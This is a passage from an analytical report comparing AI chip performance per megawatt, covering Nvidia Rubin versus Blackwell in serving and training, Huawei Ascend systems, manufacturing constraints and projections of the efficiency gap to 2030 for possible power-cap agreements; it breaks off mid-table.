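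Suppose, as a simplified example, that a Blackwell system needs 5 milliseconds to fetch the weights. To give each user 50 tokens per second, it must finish a round every 20 milliseconds, which leaves 15 for the users' own data. In those 20 milliseconds Rubin can fetch what would take Blackwell 55. After fetching the weights, it has the equivalent of 50 left for users, so it can serve 3.3 times as many. At 150 tokens per second a round lasts only 6.7 milliseconds. Blackwell has 1.7 left for users and Rubin has the equivalent of 13.3, so Rubin serves 8 times as many. At 200 tokens per second Blackwell has no time left for users and the ratio becomes infinite. A Rubin chip uses about 1.6 times the power of a GB300, so the same hardware would serve about 2 times as many users per watt at 50 tokens per second and 5 times as many at 150.

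The CoreWeave data broadly follow this pattern. The test used single exchanges with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Ibarra and colleagues compared the results with several Blackwell baselines.

| Tokens per second per user | Blackwell baseline | Rubin's gain per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | GB300, July 2026 | about 2x |
| 200 | GB300, July 2026 | about 4x |
| 300 | GB300, July 2026 | 5.4x |
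| 350 | GB300, July 2026 | GB300 cannot serve |
| Low speeds | GB200, 2025 | under 3x |
| 150 | GB200, 2025 | about 10x |
| 200 | GB200, 2025 | about 6x |

The gain over the GB300 rises until about 200 tokens per second, then narrows, then jumps to 5.4 at 300. Ibarra and colleagues attribute the jump to the GB300 barely being able to run at that speed. Anyone serving users at ordinary speeds would usually get about twice as much output from each megawatt.

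Longer tasks can give much larger gains. NVIDIA (2026) reports results from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out coding and business tasks. The median conversation length grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to 200,000 by the 300th. On the model Kimi K3, 32 Rubin GPUs produced 41,414 tokens per second using 101 kW, while 48 GB300 GPUs produced 2,210 using 60 kW. Rubin's output was 11 times as high per kilowatt and 28 times as high per GPU.

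No single part of the chip improved 28-fold. The Rubin system was handling 1,024 requests at once and the GB300 system 48, or one per GPU. Both gave each user slightly more than 50 tokens per second. The GB300 system's batch was so small that the system was probably either near its limit at that speed or running software poorly suited to the model. Its 60 kW power figure is also oddly low. It comes to 1.25 kW per GPU, less than the 1.4 kW at the top of the range that Chu and colleagues give for a Blackwell chip alone. If the 60 kW leaves out part of the system's power, the real gain is even larger.

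### Training: a much smaller gain

No user is waiting during most training, so operators can use huge batches to keep the arithmetic units busy, and the gain should be closer to the gain in peak speed. The first MLPerf Training results for Rubin, from November 2026, support this. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. NVIDIA (2026) compared Rubin with the GB300 at equal GPU counts on seven benchmarks, and CoreWeave compared its own Rubin and GB200 systems on two.

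| Benchmark | Baseline | Speed per GPU | Speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | GB300 | 2x | 1.2–1.6x |
| gpt-oss 20B; Llama 3.1 8B | GB300 | 1.6x | 1.0–1.2x |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning; FLUX.1 (images) | GB300 | 1.5x | 0.9–1.2x |
| Qwen3.5 397B reinforcement learning; DLRMv4 (recommendations) | GB300 | 1.4x | 0.9–1.1x |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | GB200 | 2.7x | 1.4–1.8x |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GB200 | 1.9x | 1.0–1.3x |

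The figures in the last column are estimates because the comparisons include GPU counts and times but not electricity use. Each is the speedup divided by the increase in rated chip power, assuming 1,400 W for the GB300, 1,200 W for the GB200 and 1,800 to 2,300 W for Rubin. The lower ends of the ranges, which assume 2,300 W, are probably more accurate because companies usually tune benchmark entries for speed.

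On most of these benchmarks, Rubin did little more training per watt than the GB300. Reinforcement learning was one of them, even though the model writes many answers during this kind of training and so might have shared in the gains from serving. DeepSeek-V3, the largest model and the most like a frontier model, improved the most. Frontier training could therefore gain more than is typical here, but even the 2.7-fold speedup over the GB200 is less than a twofold gain per watt.

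### Software on the same hardware

Software can change the figures as much as a new chip does. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* claims that software raised performance per watt on DeepSeek V4 by up to five times in a single month on Blackwell systems, with no new chip. According to SiliconANGLE, optimizations also raised the GB200's throughput per megawatt more than fourfold over three months. Nvidia notes that new models have architectural changes that need new optimizations, so the easiest gains probably come in the first months after a model's release, which is a reason not to extrapolate a fivefold monthly gain.

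Training software improves more slowly. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports gains of 20% to 85%, depending on the model, from tuning software on unchanged Nvidia hardware. These gains are still as large as many of the speedups from replacing the GB300 with Rubin.

Software is also the main reason CoreWeave's tenfold figure shrinks when Ibarra and colleagues use a newer baseline. They consider the 2025 data accurate, but a buyer in July 2026 could run the GB200 with a year of software improvements. They see some sense in comparing the two systems at the same early stage, since Rubin's software will improve too. But the current baseline is the relevant one for a buyer choosing between chips today.

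The old baseline makes more sense for measuring how much a megawatt cap has loosened since 2025. A party that ran GB200s with 2025 software and now runs Rubin gets about ten times as many tokens from each megawatt at 150 tokens per second per user. But part of that gain would have come without new chips, so a rule against hardware upgrades could not have prevented that part.

Besides raising utilization, better software can reduce the number of operations needed for each answer. MLPerf Endpoints systems, for example, store the results of processing a shared set of instructions and reuse them for later requests. Such savings have no obvious limit, and FLOP/s figures don't measure them.

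### Vendor claims and outside tests

The largest figures come from Nvidia. Its thirtyfold claim is based on AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions. Nvidia ran the test itself and published the result while SemiAnalysis's review was pending. Like the tenfold claims, the thirtyfold claim is an "up to" figure, which means it is the best point on a curve.

Outside tests have mainly shown how much these claims depend on test conditions. When NVIDIA publicized CoreWeave's tenfold result in July, it didn't mention that the GB200 baseline dated from 2025. Ibarra and colleagues pointed this out, and their comparison with the GB300 found roughly a twofold gain at ordinary speeds. They hadn't verified CoreWeave's data, which came from a pre-production rack.

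SemiAnalysis publishes its benchmark suite InferenceX, which includes AgentX, as free open-source software, so other people can inspect the method and rerun the tests. SemiAnalysis tests systems regularly, which makes it possible to separate the effect of new software from that of new chips. But its energy figures use estimates of the power a data center must set aside for each system, not meter readings, so an error in those estimates would directly affect the figures for tokens per megawatt.

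MLCommons, the industry consortium behind MLPerf, sets common rules and reviews results, but not every number based on MLPerf is independent. Nvidia submitted the Rubin result on Kimi K3 itself, and Koparkar (2026) marks it as provisional in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*. By contrast, MLCommons had verified the GB300 result. MLCommons also has a procedure, MLPerf Power, for metering a system's electricity during the test. A metered training run on Rubin would be far better evidence than an estimate made by dividing performance by rated chip power.

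### Total processing performance

TPP avoids some of these problems by multiplying speed by bit length. Epoch AI lists the H100 at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Rubin does 17,500 trillion FP8 operations or 35,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, both of which give a TPP of 140,000. Rubin has 8.8 times the H100's TPP and 2.6 to 3.3 times its rated power, so its TPP per watt is 2.7 to 3.4 times as high.

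| | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP in BF16 | 15,800 | 40,000 | 64,000 |
| TPP in 8-bit | 15,800 | 40,000 | 140,000 |
| TPP in FP4 | none | 40,000 | 140,000 |
| Chip power | 700 W | about 1,200 W | 1,800 or 2,300 W |
| Highest TPP per watt | 23 | 33 | 61–78 |

On the H100 and GB200, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, so TPP is the same in every format. Rubin is slower in BF16 than this pattern would predict, so its TPP is only 64,000 in that format, compared with a maximum of 140,000. The export rules use a chip's highest TPP, so Rubin counts as 140,000 even if its owner trains only in BF16.

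TPP also ignores memory, networking and software. Epoch AI uses it to convert chips into H100-equivalents, but cautions that TPP compares chips on paper and that real performance depends on the workload. Rubin's TPP per watt is 1.8 to 2.3 times that of Blackwell's GB200. That gain is larger than most of the training results and far smaller than the best results for serving users.

### Measures for training and for deployment

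For a limit on training, the most useful measure is dense peak speed per watt in the lowest precision that developers use for large runs. In 2026 that is probably FP8, and for Rubin the FP8 figure and TPP lead to the same result. Negotiators can calculate the measure from a specification sheet before the chip ships, if they trust the sheet. It probably overstates the performance early buyers get, but software tuning can later recover some of the difference. If FP4 training works well enough for frontier models, negotiators would need to switch to FP4, and the measured compute of existing Rubin sites would double.

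For a limit on deployment, tokens per megawatt is a better measure than peak speed, which can be badly misleading. The figures are comparable only if they use the same models, conversation lengths and speed per user. Negotiators would also need to test at several speeds, because the gain for the same pair of systems could be a factor of 2 at one speed and 5 at another. An outside body would have to repeat the tests every few months, because results from the day the cap was signed would soon be out of date even if no party bought a new chip.

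## How much compute per megawatt do Nvidia and Ascend fleets get today?

At rated power, a megawatt of Nvidia's 2026 Rubin racks supplies about four times as much BF16 compute as a megawatt of Huawei's newest Ascend cabinets, and nine to ten times as much FP8 or FP4. Nvidia's best 2025 systems supplied only 2.3 to 2.6 times as much BF16 compute per megawatt as Huawei's. The 2026 ratios depend heavily on one Huawei power figure that is probably a maximum, so the real gap may be smaller.

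### The Ascend line

Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019 with a single compute die (one piece of silicon). The Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, joins two dies in one package and does 780 trillion BF16 operations per second, about four-fifths as many as an H100. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin et al., 2025) reports that the chip also supports INT8, an 8-bit integer format, but not the floating-point format FP8. The paper's efficiency figures imply an INT8 speed of about 1,500 trillion operations per second. An INT8 version of the model DeepSeek-R1 scored about as well as the official one on 16 benchmarks, so INT8 can evidently replace FP8 when serving users. It is a less obvious substitute in training, where developers have mostly used floating-point formats.

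The Ascend 950, which Huawei began selling in 2026, adds support for FP8 and FP4. It comes in two versions with the same compute dies. The 950PR has slower, cheaper memory and suits reading prompts, while the 950DT has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which suits writing answers. Glenn K. Lockwood, who compiles specifications of AI hardware, lists the fastest 950DT at 547 trillion operations per second in BF16, 1,034 trillion in FP8 and 2,007 trillion in FP4. In BF16, the 950DT is 30% slower than the 910C, but it also has much less silicon. Epoch AI puts its two compute dies at about 400 mm² each, compared with 665 mm² for the 910C's.

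### CloudMatrix 384 and the GB200

Huawei's flagship system of 2025, the CloudMatrix 384, fills 16 racks, 12 with its 384 Ascend 910C chips and four with network switches. It delivers 300 PFLOPS in BF16, compared with 180 PFLOPS for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which draws on SemiAnalysis's research, puts the CloudMatrix's power draw at 559 kW and the NVL72's at 145 kW, including networking and storage. Huawei's system thus delivers 1.67 times the compute at 3.9 times the power, so Nvidia's delivers about 2.3 times as much compute per watt.

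SemiAnalysis's own article, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), gives slightly higher figures. It puts the system's power at 4.1 times the GB200 rack's and its energy per operation at 2.5 times, though the subtitle gives 2.6. Both articles give the same speeds, so the difference must come from the power figures. A power ratio of 4.1 gives 2.5 times the energy per operation, and 2.6 would need a ratio of about 4.3. If the CloudMatrix draws 559 kW, these ratios put the GB200 rack at 136 kW or 129 kW instead of 145 kW. SemiAnalysis probably revised its estimates, and the difference does not affect the comparison's conclusion.

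The 559 kW, or 1.46 kW per chip, is also an estimate, but it fits Huawei's ratings for older hardware. A Huawei datasheet hosted by CMC Microsystems (2021) gives a maximum of 5.6 kW for a server with eight original Ascend 910s, or 0.7 kW per chip, and Huawei rates a cabinet of 64 Ascend chips at a maximum of 43 kW, or 0.67 kW per chip. At those rates, a chip with two dies instead of one might need 1.3 to 1.4 kW. That leaves little of the 1.46 kW for the switch racks and the system's 6,912 optical transceivers, so 559 kW could be slightly low. The 145 kW for Nvidia comes to 2.0 kW per GPU, which is plausible for a 1.2 kW chip with its share of CPUs, networking and storage.

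In 8-bit arithmetic the gap was about the same, at 2.4 times, if INT8 counts as equal to FP8. The GB200 also supports FP4, so a party serving users at each chip's lowest supported precision would have got almost five times as many operations per watt from the GB200.

Huawei had little reason to make its system more efficient. Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of advanced chips but not of electricity, having added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has. It therefore made sense for Huawei to connect five times as many chips as Nvidia does, using power-hungry optical links instead of the copper Nvidia uses inside its rack. A megawatt cap would penalize that choice. Huawei could respond by designing for efficiency or by running more chips at lower speed, though the second option requires chips that it lacks.

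### The Atlas 950 and Rubin

The 950DT goes into a liquid-cooled system called the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Each compute cabinet holds 64 chips and, according to Huawei's specifications, delivers 31.1 PFLOPS in BF16, 58.8 in FP8 and 114.1 in FP4, and uses "~100 kW". A 100 MW site would hold 1,000 of these cabinets. The table compares them with the older systems and Nvidia's Rubin.

| 100 MW of | Chips | BF16 | 8-bit | FP4 |
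|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C (CloudMatrix 384) | 69,000 | 54 EFLOPS | 103 EFLOPS | none |
| GB200 at 145 kW a rack | 50,000 | 124 EFLOPS | 248 EFLOPS | 497 EFLOPS |
| Ascend 950DT (Atlas 950) | 64,000 | 31 EFLOPS | 59 EFLOPS | 114 EFLOPS |
| Rubin at the higher setting | 31,000 | 125 EFLOPS | 550 EFLOPS | 1,100 EFLOPS |
| Rubin, Nvidia's count | 40,000 | 160 EFLOPS | 700 EFLOPS | 1,400 EFLOPS |

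The GB200 figures here are lower than at Nvidia's density because the 145 kW includes networking and storage outside the rack. The 910C's 8-bit figure is for INT8.

Nvidia's Rubin delivers 4.0 times as much compute per megawatt as Huawei's Ascend 950DT in BF16, 9.4 times as much in FP8 and 9.6 times as much in FP4. These ratios compare Nvidia's rack at its higher power setting with Huawei's cabinet at its rated power. This is fairer than using Nvidia's count of 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which is optimistic and puts the lead at 5 times in BF16 and 12 times in FP8 and FP4.

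Huawei's cabinet uses a slower version of the 950DT. Its speeds work out to 486 trillion BF16 operations per second per chip, which matches a version that Lockwood lists with 32 of the design's 36 matrix cores active. Chipmakers commonly switch off some cores so they can sell dies with defects. Huawei has also lowered the advertised FP8 speed of its 1,024-chip configuration from 1 EFLOPS to 0.9, in line with 16 of these cabinets. A cabinet of fully working chips would be about 12% faster, though it might also draw more power.

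Huawei's speeds also make its chip look slightly better against Nvidia's, because they include the chip's vector units, which handle simpler arithmetic, as well as its matrix cores, while Nvidia's figures count only tensor cores. Lockwood notes that the matrix cores run FP8 at twice the FP16 rate and FP4 at four times. Given Huawei's totals of 486 trillion operations per second in BF16, 919 trillion in FP8 and 1,784 trillion in FP4, the matrix cores must supply about 433 trillion of the BF16 total and the vector units 53 trillion. Leaving out the vector units would raise the BF16 gap from a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 and barely change the FP4 gap.

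### How far to trust the 100 kW

The power figure matters more than these details. It covers one compute cabinet, but a full SuperPoD of 8,192 chips has 128 compute cabinets and 32 communication cabinets, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*. If each communication cabinet also drew 100 kW, which is probably too much for switches, Huawei's compute per megawatt would fall by 20%, and the gaps would grow to 5 times in BF16 and 12 times in FP8. Nvidia's rack power also leaves out some networking, but less, because the switches that connect its 72 GPUs are inside the rack. Neither rated figure includes the site's cooling plant, but that affects the ratio only if the sites' PUEs differ.

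The opposite error, overstating the cabinet's power draw, may be larger. Huawei's *Atlas 800 AI Server* listing gives "~14.5 kW" for the Atlas 650E, an air-cooled server with eight 950DT chips, and another Huawei specification lists the same 14.5 kW as the "maximum input power consumption". The cabinet's "~100 kW" is therefore probably a maximum too, and the cabinet may draw much less on real workloads.

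The Atlas 350, a Huawei plug-in card with one 950PR chip, gives some idea of how much less. Lockwood lists it at under 600 W and 425 trillion BF16 operations per second, or 0.7 trillion per watt, more than twice the cabinet's 0.31. At the card's efficiency, the cabinet's 64 slightly faster chips would need about 44 kW. The other 56 kW would have to cover 16 CPUs, faster memory, network links, power conversion and any safety margin. With the card at 600 W and Rubin's chip at 2,300 W, Rubin does 2.5 times as much BF16 compute per watt and a little under 6 times as much in FP8 and FP4. Those ratios are probably too low for a whole system, because the card has slower memory than the 950DT and relies on a host server for the other components. Metered power for an Atlas 950 cabinet would most likely give ratios between the two sets.

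The air-cooled Atlas 650E server has the lowest rated compute per megawatt of the three products. A 100 MW site full of them would supply 23 EFLOPS in BF16 and 44 in FP8, a quarter less than the cabinets. Huawei sells the server for standard air-cooled data centers, so a party that could not refit its buildings for liquid cooling would be further behind under a cap.

### Why BF16 efficiency seems to have fallen

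Ascend's BF16 performance per watt fell 42%, from 0.54 trillion operations per second in the CloudMatrix to 0.31 in the Atlas 950 cabinet. Nvidia's barely changed between the GB200 and Rubin at its higher setting. On those figures, Nvidia's BF16 lead grew from 2.3 to 4.0 times entirely because of Ascend's decline. With Nvidia's more generous count, that decline still explains about two-thirds of the growth. In 8-bit arithmetic, the lead grew more because Nvidia improved. Rubin more than doubled the GB200's FP8 performance per watt, while Ascend's 8-bit figure fell by about 43%.

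If these figures are accurate, a party under a megawatt cap would lose 16-bit compute by upgrading from 910Cs. It would gain only in FP4, where the 950DT cabinet offers just 11% more operations per megawatt than the 910C does in INT8.

Part of the fall could come from comparing a maximum rating with SemiAnalysis's estimate of system power. If an Atlas 950 cabinet drew 58 kW, the 950DT would match the 910C. But Huawei's ratings for its own servers also show a decline. The server with eight original Ascend 910s did 2.56 PFLOPS in FP16 at a maximum of 5.6 kW, or 0.46 TFLOPS per watt. The Atlas 650E, which also has eight chips, does 0.23 TFLOPS per watt at maximum power. Some real system-level decline therefore seems likely, although the newer server is a different product with far more memory and networking.

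That extra equipment is one reason to expect a decline. The 950DT fetches data from memory at 4.0 terabytes per second, up from 3.2 for the 910C, and Huawei advertises 2.5 times the link speed between chips. Since the cabinet's chips also do 38% less BF16 arithmetic, each operation has twice as much memory bandwidth and four times as much link bandwidth. Moving data uses energy, and Huawei has chosen to devote more of its power to it. This could help when serving users, where memory and links are often the bottleneck, but peak FLOP/s per watt doesn't measure that benefit.

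The other possible explanation is the change of factory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, but Epoch AI expects the 950 to depend much more on SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Export controls prevent SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines. If chips made with SMIC's process use more energy per operation than those made with TSMC's, that would directly lower the 950's efficiency.

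There is little evidence for this direct effect. According to Epoch AI, the 950 uses SMIC's N+3 process, which packs 113 million transistors into a square millimeter and belongs to the 5–7 nanometer class, so it is at least as dense as TSMC's 7-nanometer process. The 950DT in the cabinet does 0.61 trillion BF16 operations per second for each square millimeter of compute die, compared with about 0.59 trillion for the 910C. However, density and speed do not determine energy use, and no public measurement compares the power of the two chips under the same load.

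The case is stronger that SMIC's process lowers performance per watt indirectly, through low yields. Larger dies are more likely to contain defects, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the 950DT's dies because SMIC's process yields fewer good ones. Each 950DT therefore does less computation, so the power used by its memory, links, CPUs and fans is spread over fewer operations. If Epoch AI is right, SMIC's yields would lower performance per watt even if its transistors were as efficient as TSMC's.

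### Who made the 910C

The foundry explanation also holds only if TSMC made most 910Cs, and published accounts disagree on this. Lockwood, citing a press report, writes that SMIC makes the 910C's compute dies on its N+2 process. Patel and colleagues write that TSMC made the vast majority of 910B and 910C chips, and that the US government, the research firm TechInsights and others found TSMC dies in every sample they examined.

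TSMC and SMIC have both made chips in the Ascend 910 family. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* reports that TSMC produced the original 910 until US sanctions ended the arrangement in September 2020. Huawei then redesigned the die for SMIC's N+1 process. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei later got around the sanctions by buying about $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometer wafers through another company, Sophgo.

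The best evidence of who made the dies in Ascend chips comes from teardowns, in which a laboratory opens a chip and identifies its maker from the silicon. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights had found a TSMC-made 910B. A year later, TechInsights concluded that TSMC had made the dies in multiple samples of the 910C, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC did not dispute the finding and replied, according to Notebookcheck, that the die was the same one TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024 and that it had since halted production and sales.

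Huawei also appears to have had enough TSMC dies for all its 910Cs. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimates of 910C production in 2025 and 2026 add up to 1.04 million. TSMC therefore most likely made most 910Cs, though a few teardowns can't rule out a minority from SMIC. If SMIC did make some, running one beside a TSMC-made 910C and metering both would be a clean test of the foundry explanation.

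### Utilization: CANN and CUDA

Peak speed per megawatt leaves out how well each company's software uses its chips. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's software for programming Ascend chips, far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and expects Ascend's real performance to fall further below its peak than Nvidia's does. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

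For serving, however, Huawei has published results in which its chips make better use of their peak speed than Nvidia's. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 chips of a CloudMatrix 384 and divided the output by the chips' peak 8-bit speed. When generating answers, the 910C produced 1.29 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second of peak speed, compared with 1.10 for an H100 running the serving program SGLang. When processing prompts, the figures were 3.76 and 3.18. The CloudMatrix network probably helps. Overlapping computation with communication raised output by only 6% to 9% on Huawei's system, compared with a reported 35% on H100s, because the Ascend chips already spent less time waiting for one another.

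Huawei ran this test on its own system and compared the results with those other groups had published under slightly different conditions. Measuring output per operation also favors the 910C, which has almost as much memory bandwidth as an H100 but does only three-quarters as much 8-bit arithmetic. In a task that depends largely on memory, the 910C would score well even if the software were equally good. Comparing output per watt avoids this problem. At 1.46 kW per chip, the 910C's 1,943 tokens per second come to about 1,300 per kilowatt, while the H100's 2,172, at 1 kW per chip, come to about 2,200. The H100 therefore serves about 1.6 times as many tokens per megawatt, less than the 1.9 times that peak 8-bit speeds would predict.

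The 910C's result, like Blackwell's and Rubin's, depends on how quickly it must produce each token. In Zuo and colleagues' main test, which allowed 50 milliseconds per token, output was 1,943 tokens per second. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, it fell to 538. They did not compare the 910C with a GB200 or Rubin, whose advantage over older hardware is greatest when users want fast answers.

One careful deployment by Huawei's own engineers doesn't show what an ordinary Ascend customer achieves. In a SemiAnalysis measurement cited by Epoch AI, the choice of serving program alone changed output almost fivefold, even on a GB300 rack. The DeepSeek episode suggests that utilization in training is lower on Ascend, but it doesn't show how much lower. If an Ascend fleet trained at 30% utilization and an Nvidia fleet at 40%, the fourfold gap in peak BF16 speed would become a 5.3-fold gap in useful compute.

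### Mixed fleets

A megawatt cap would apply to everything a party runs, and the Chinese and American fleets each include several products, as does the Ascend part of China's fleet. Lockwood records Huawei's claim that it had deployed more than 1,000 CloudMatrix-type systems by September 2026, which would draw about 560 MW in total if all were full systems. The 950 had only just entered commercial use, and Epoch AI estimates that half of the Ascend chips made in 2026 are 950PRs, 29% are 910Cs and only 21% are 950DTs. Since the installed 910Cs get 54 EFLOPS from 100 MW by SemiAnalysis's power estimate, the Ascend fleet in use today probably gets more BF16 compute per megawatt than the Atlas 950 figures suggest.

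China also has chips from Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, though Epoch AI attributes about 80% of domestic AI compute production to Huawei. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips. DeepSeek has served its models on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and Zuo and colleagues' figures imply that the H800 matches the H100's 8-bit speed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were still buying Nvidia GPUs in 2026, including models more powerful than those made for the Chinese market.

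The US fleet includes many older Nvidia chips, as well as Google's TPUs and chips from AMD and others. The older Nvidia chips lower the US average for compute per watt, at least in 8-bit arithmetic. The non-Nvidia chips don't necessarily lower it, since Meta's MTIA did more 16-bit work per watt than an H100.

Suppose that China splits 100 MW equally between Atlas 950 cabinets and H800s, which draw 1 kW each including their share of the server, and that the United States splits 100 MW equally between H100s and Rubin racks at the higher setting. China would have 65 EFLOPS in BF16 and 128 in 8-bit arithmetic, and the United States would have 112 and 374. The United States would therefore have 1.7 times as much compute in BF16 and 2.9 times as much in 8-bit, compared with 4.0 and 9.4 times if both countries used only the newest systems. The gap narrows mostly because of the H800s, which would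 supply more than three-quarters of China's compute from half of its power.

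## Will the gap per megawatt widen by 2030?

By 2030, a megawatt of Nvidia hardware could supply 4 to 21 times as much FP8 compute as a megawatt of Ascend hardware, compared with 9.4 times in 2026. The most detailed public forecast of a growing Nvidia lead is about speed per chip, which is a poor guide to compute under a power cap because Nvidia's faster chips also draw more power. The ratio per megawatt will probably change little before 2028. After that, it seems more likely to rise than to fall, mainly because Nvidia plans to move to a much denser manufacturing process.

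### The ratio under equal caps

Suppose two parties have the same cap and both use all of it. When one party's compute is divided by the other's, the megawatts cancel:

ratio of compute = ratio of fleet efficiencies × ratio of utilizations ÷ ratio of PUEs

If utilization and PUE stay in the same proportion, only fleet efficiency can change the ratio over time. With an Nvidia fleet that improves at a rate n per year and an Ascend fleet that improves at a rate a, the rule is:

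ratio after t years = ratio today × ((1 + n) ÷ (1 + a))^t

For example, if Nvidia's fleet improves by 35% a year and Ascend's by 10%, the ratio between them grows by about 23% a year and doubles in 3.4 years. Cutting both caps by the same percentage leaves the ratio unchanged.

The rule assumes that both parties have enough chips to use their megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. At the Atlas 950's rated power of about 1.6 kW per chip, Huawei's output would use about 2,300 MW. If each party had a cap of 10,000 MW, an all-Ascend fleet would take more than four years to reach it at that rate of production. Until then, Nvidia's lead in compute would be larger than the efficiency ratio.

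### Ratio, difference and lag

The difference in compute between two sides can grow while the ratio holds steady or shrinks. In BF16, 100 MW of Rubin supplies 125 EFLOPS and 100 MW of the Atlas 950 supplies 31. If both improve by 30% a year, the same power will supply 357 and 89 EFLOPS after four years. The ratio will still be 4, but the difference will have grown from 94 to 268 EFLOPS.

The lead can also be expressed in years, as the time Ascend needs to reach the efficiency that Nvidia has now:

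lag = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(1 + a)

If both sides improve by 30% a year, a ratio of 4 means a lag of 5.3 years. If progress slowed to 15% a year, the same ratio would mean a lag of 9.9 years. The ratio can also grow while the lag stays about the same. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, but expects the ratio of their speeds to more than double by 2027. Both can be true if Nvidia's chips improve faster than they used to, because the same lag then produces a larger ratio.

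The gap in training time shrinks when both sides' chips improve at the same rate. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP in BF16 takes 23 days on 100 MW of Rubin and 93 days on 100 MW of Ascend. If both sides' chips become 30% more efficient each year, the same run takes 8 and 33 days after four years. The Nvidia party's lead falls from 70 days to 25, although the ratio between the two times stays the same.

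The difference in EFLOPS is very hard to shrink because it falls only if Ascend's growth rate divided by Nvidia's is larger than the ratio of Nvidia's EFLOPS to Ascend's. At today's FP8 ratio of 9.4, if Nvidia improved by just 15% a year, Ascend would have to improve by more than 140% a year for the difference to shrink. An agreement to keep the difference constant would therefore fail almost immediately, while an agreement to keep the ratio constant is at least possible to meet.

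### What makes an operation cheaper

Under Ho and colleagues' formula, designers can save energy with smaller transistors, shorter wires or lower voltage. They can also use fewer bits per number and move less data between the chip, its memory and other chips.

Nvidia's most secure advantage is its smaller transistors. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimeter, twice the density of SMIC's N+3. US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI expects Chinese replacements only after 2030. It thinks SMIC can't go beyond a 5-nanometer-class process until then. SMIC could get more out of its older machines by exposing each layer more times, but this lowers output and raises costs. Huawei has built its strategy around this limit, announcing in 2025 that it would meet demand with large systems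 made on processes "practically available to the Chinese mainland".

TSMC aims to start producing chips on its 1.6-nanometer-class A16 process by 2028 and its 1.4-nanometer-class A14 process by 2029. SMIC will move to N+4, which is about 20% denser than N+3, and then to N+5. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's throughout. This constant twofold advantage would help Nvidia every year but would not by itself make the ratio grow.

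Density is also only a rough guide to energy use. If SMIC fit 20% more transistors into each square millimeter by shrinking everything evenly, the wires would be about 9% shorter. At the same voltage, they would use about 9% less energy, which is a small gain for a new process.

Lower voltage saves more, because energy use rises with the square of voltage, but it also makes a chip run more slowly. A company with plenty of silicon can compensate by using more chips, but Huawei acknowledged in September 2026 that it couldn't make enough for the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. A tight power cap would still give Huawei's customers a reason to trade speed for efficiency, since they couldn't use chips they had no power to run.

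Both companies plan to shorten wires further by stacking layers of logic. Nvidia is likely to do this first. Its Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on A16. Epoch AI estimates that this will give over 500 million transistors per square millimeter of footprint, nearly four times as many as an Ascend chip on N+4. Much of that extra density just adds transistors, which also use power. The efficiency gain comes from A16's smaller transistors and the shorter connections between layers.

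Nvidia claims that a custom base layer for its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will cut the memory's power use by 15%, while China's own HBM is about two generations behind the best available. Nvidia and Huawei both already have 4-bit formats, and Huawei has the most room to catch up in this area.

### The 17.5-fold gap between chips

Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's chips will go from about 7 times as fast as Huawei's to about 17.5 times as fast by 2027. The first figure compares the B300's 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4 with the Ascend 950's 2 PFLOPS. The second matches Rubin's 35 PFLOPS divided by the Ascend 950's 2.

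A chip-for-chip comparison ignores power. At rated power, a Rubin GPU and its share of the rack draw 3.2 kW, about twice as much as an Ascend 950DT and its share of the cabinet, which halves Nvidia's lead under a megawatt cap. Part of the forecast growth also disappears, because the Rubin chip itself draws about 1.6 times as much power as the B300, the GPU in the GB300 system.

The forecast also predates Huawei's latest roadmap. At its 2025 conference, Huawei announced three series of chips (the 950, 960 and 970) for the following three years. In September 2026 it brought the first 960 chip forward by nine months and published specifications for the 970 and 980, which Tom's Hardware lists.

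| Chip | Due | FP8 | FP4 | Memory bandwidth | SMIC process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 4.0 TB/s | N+3 |
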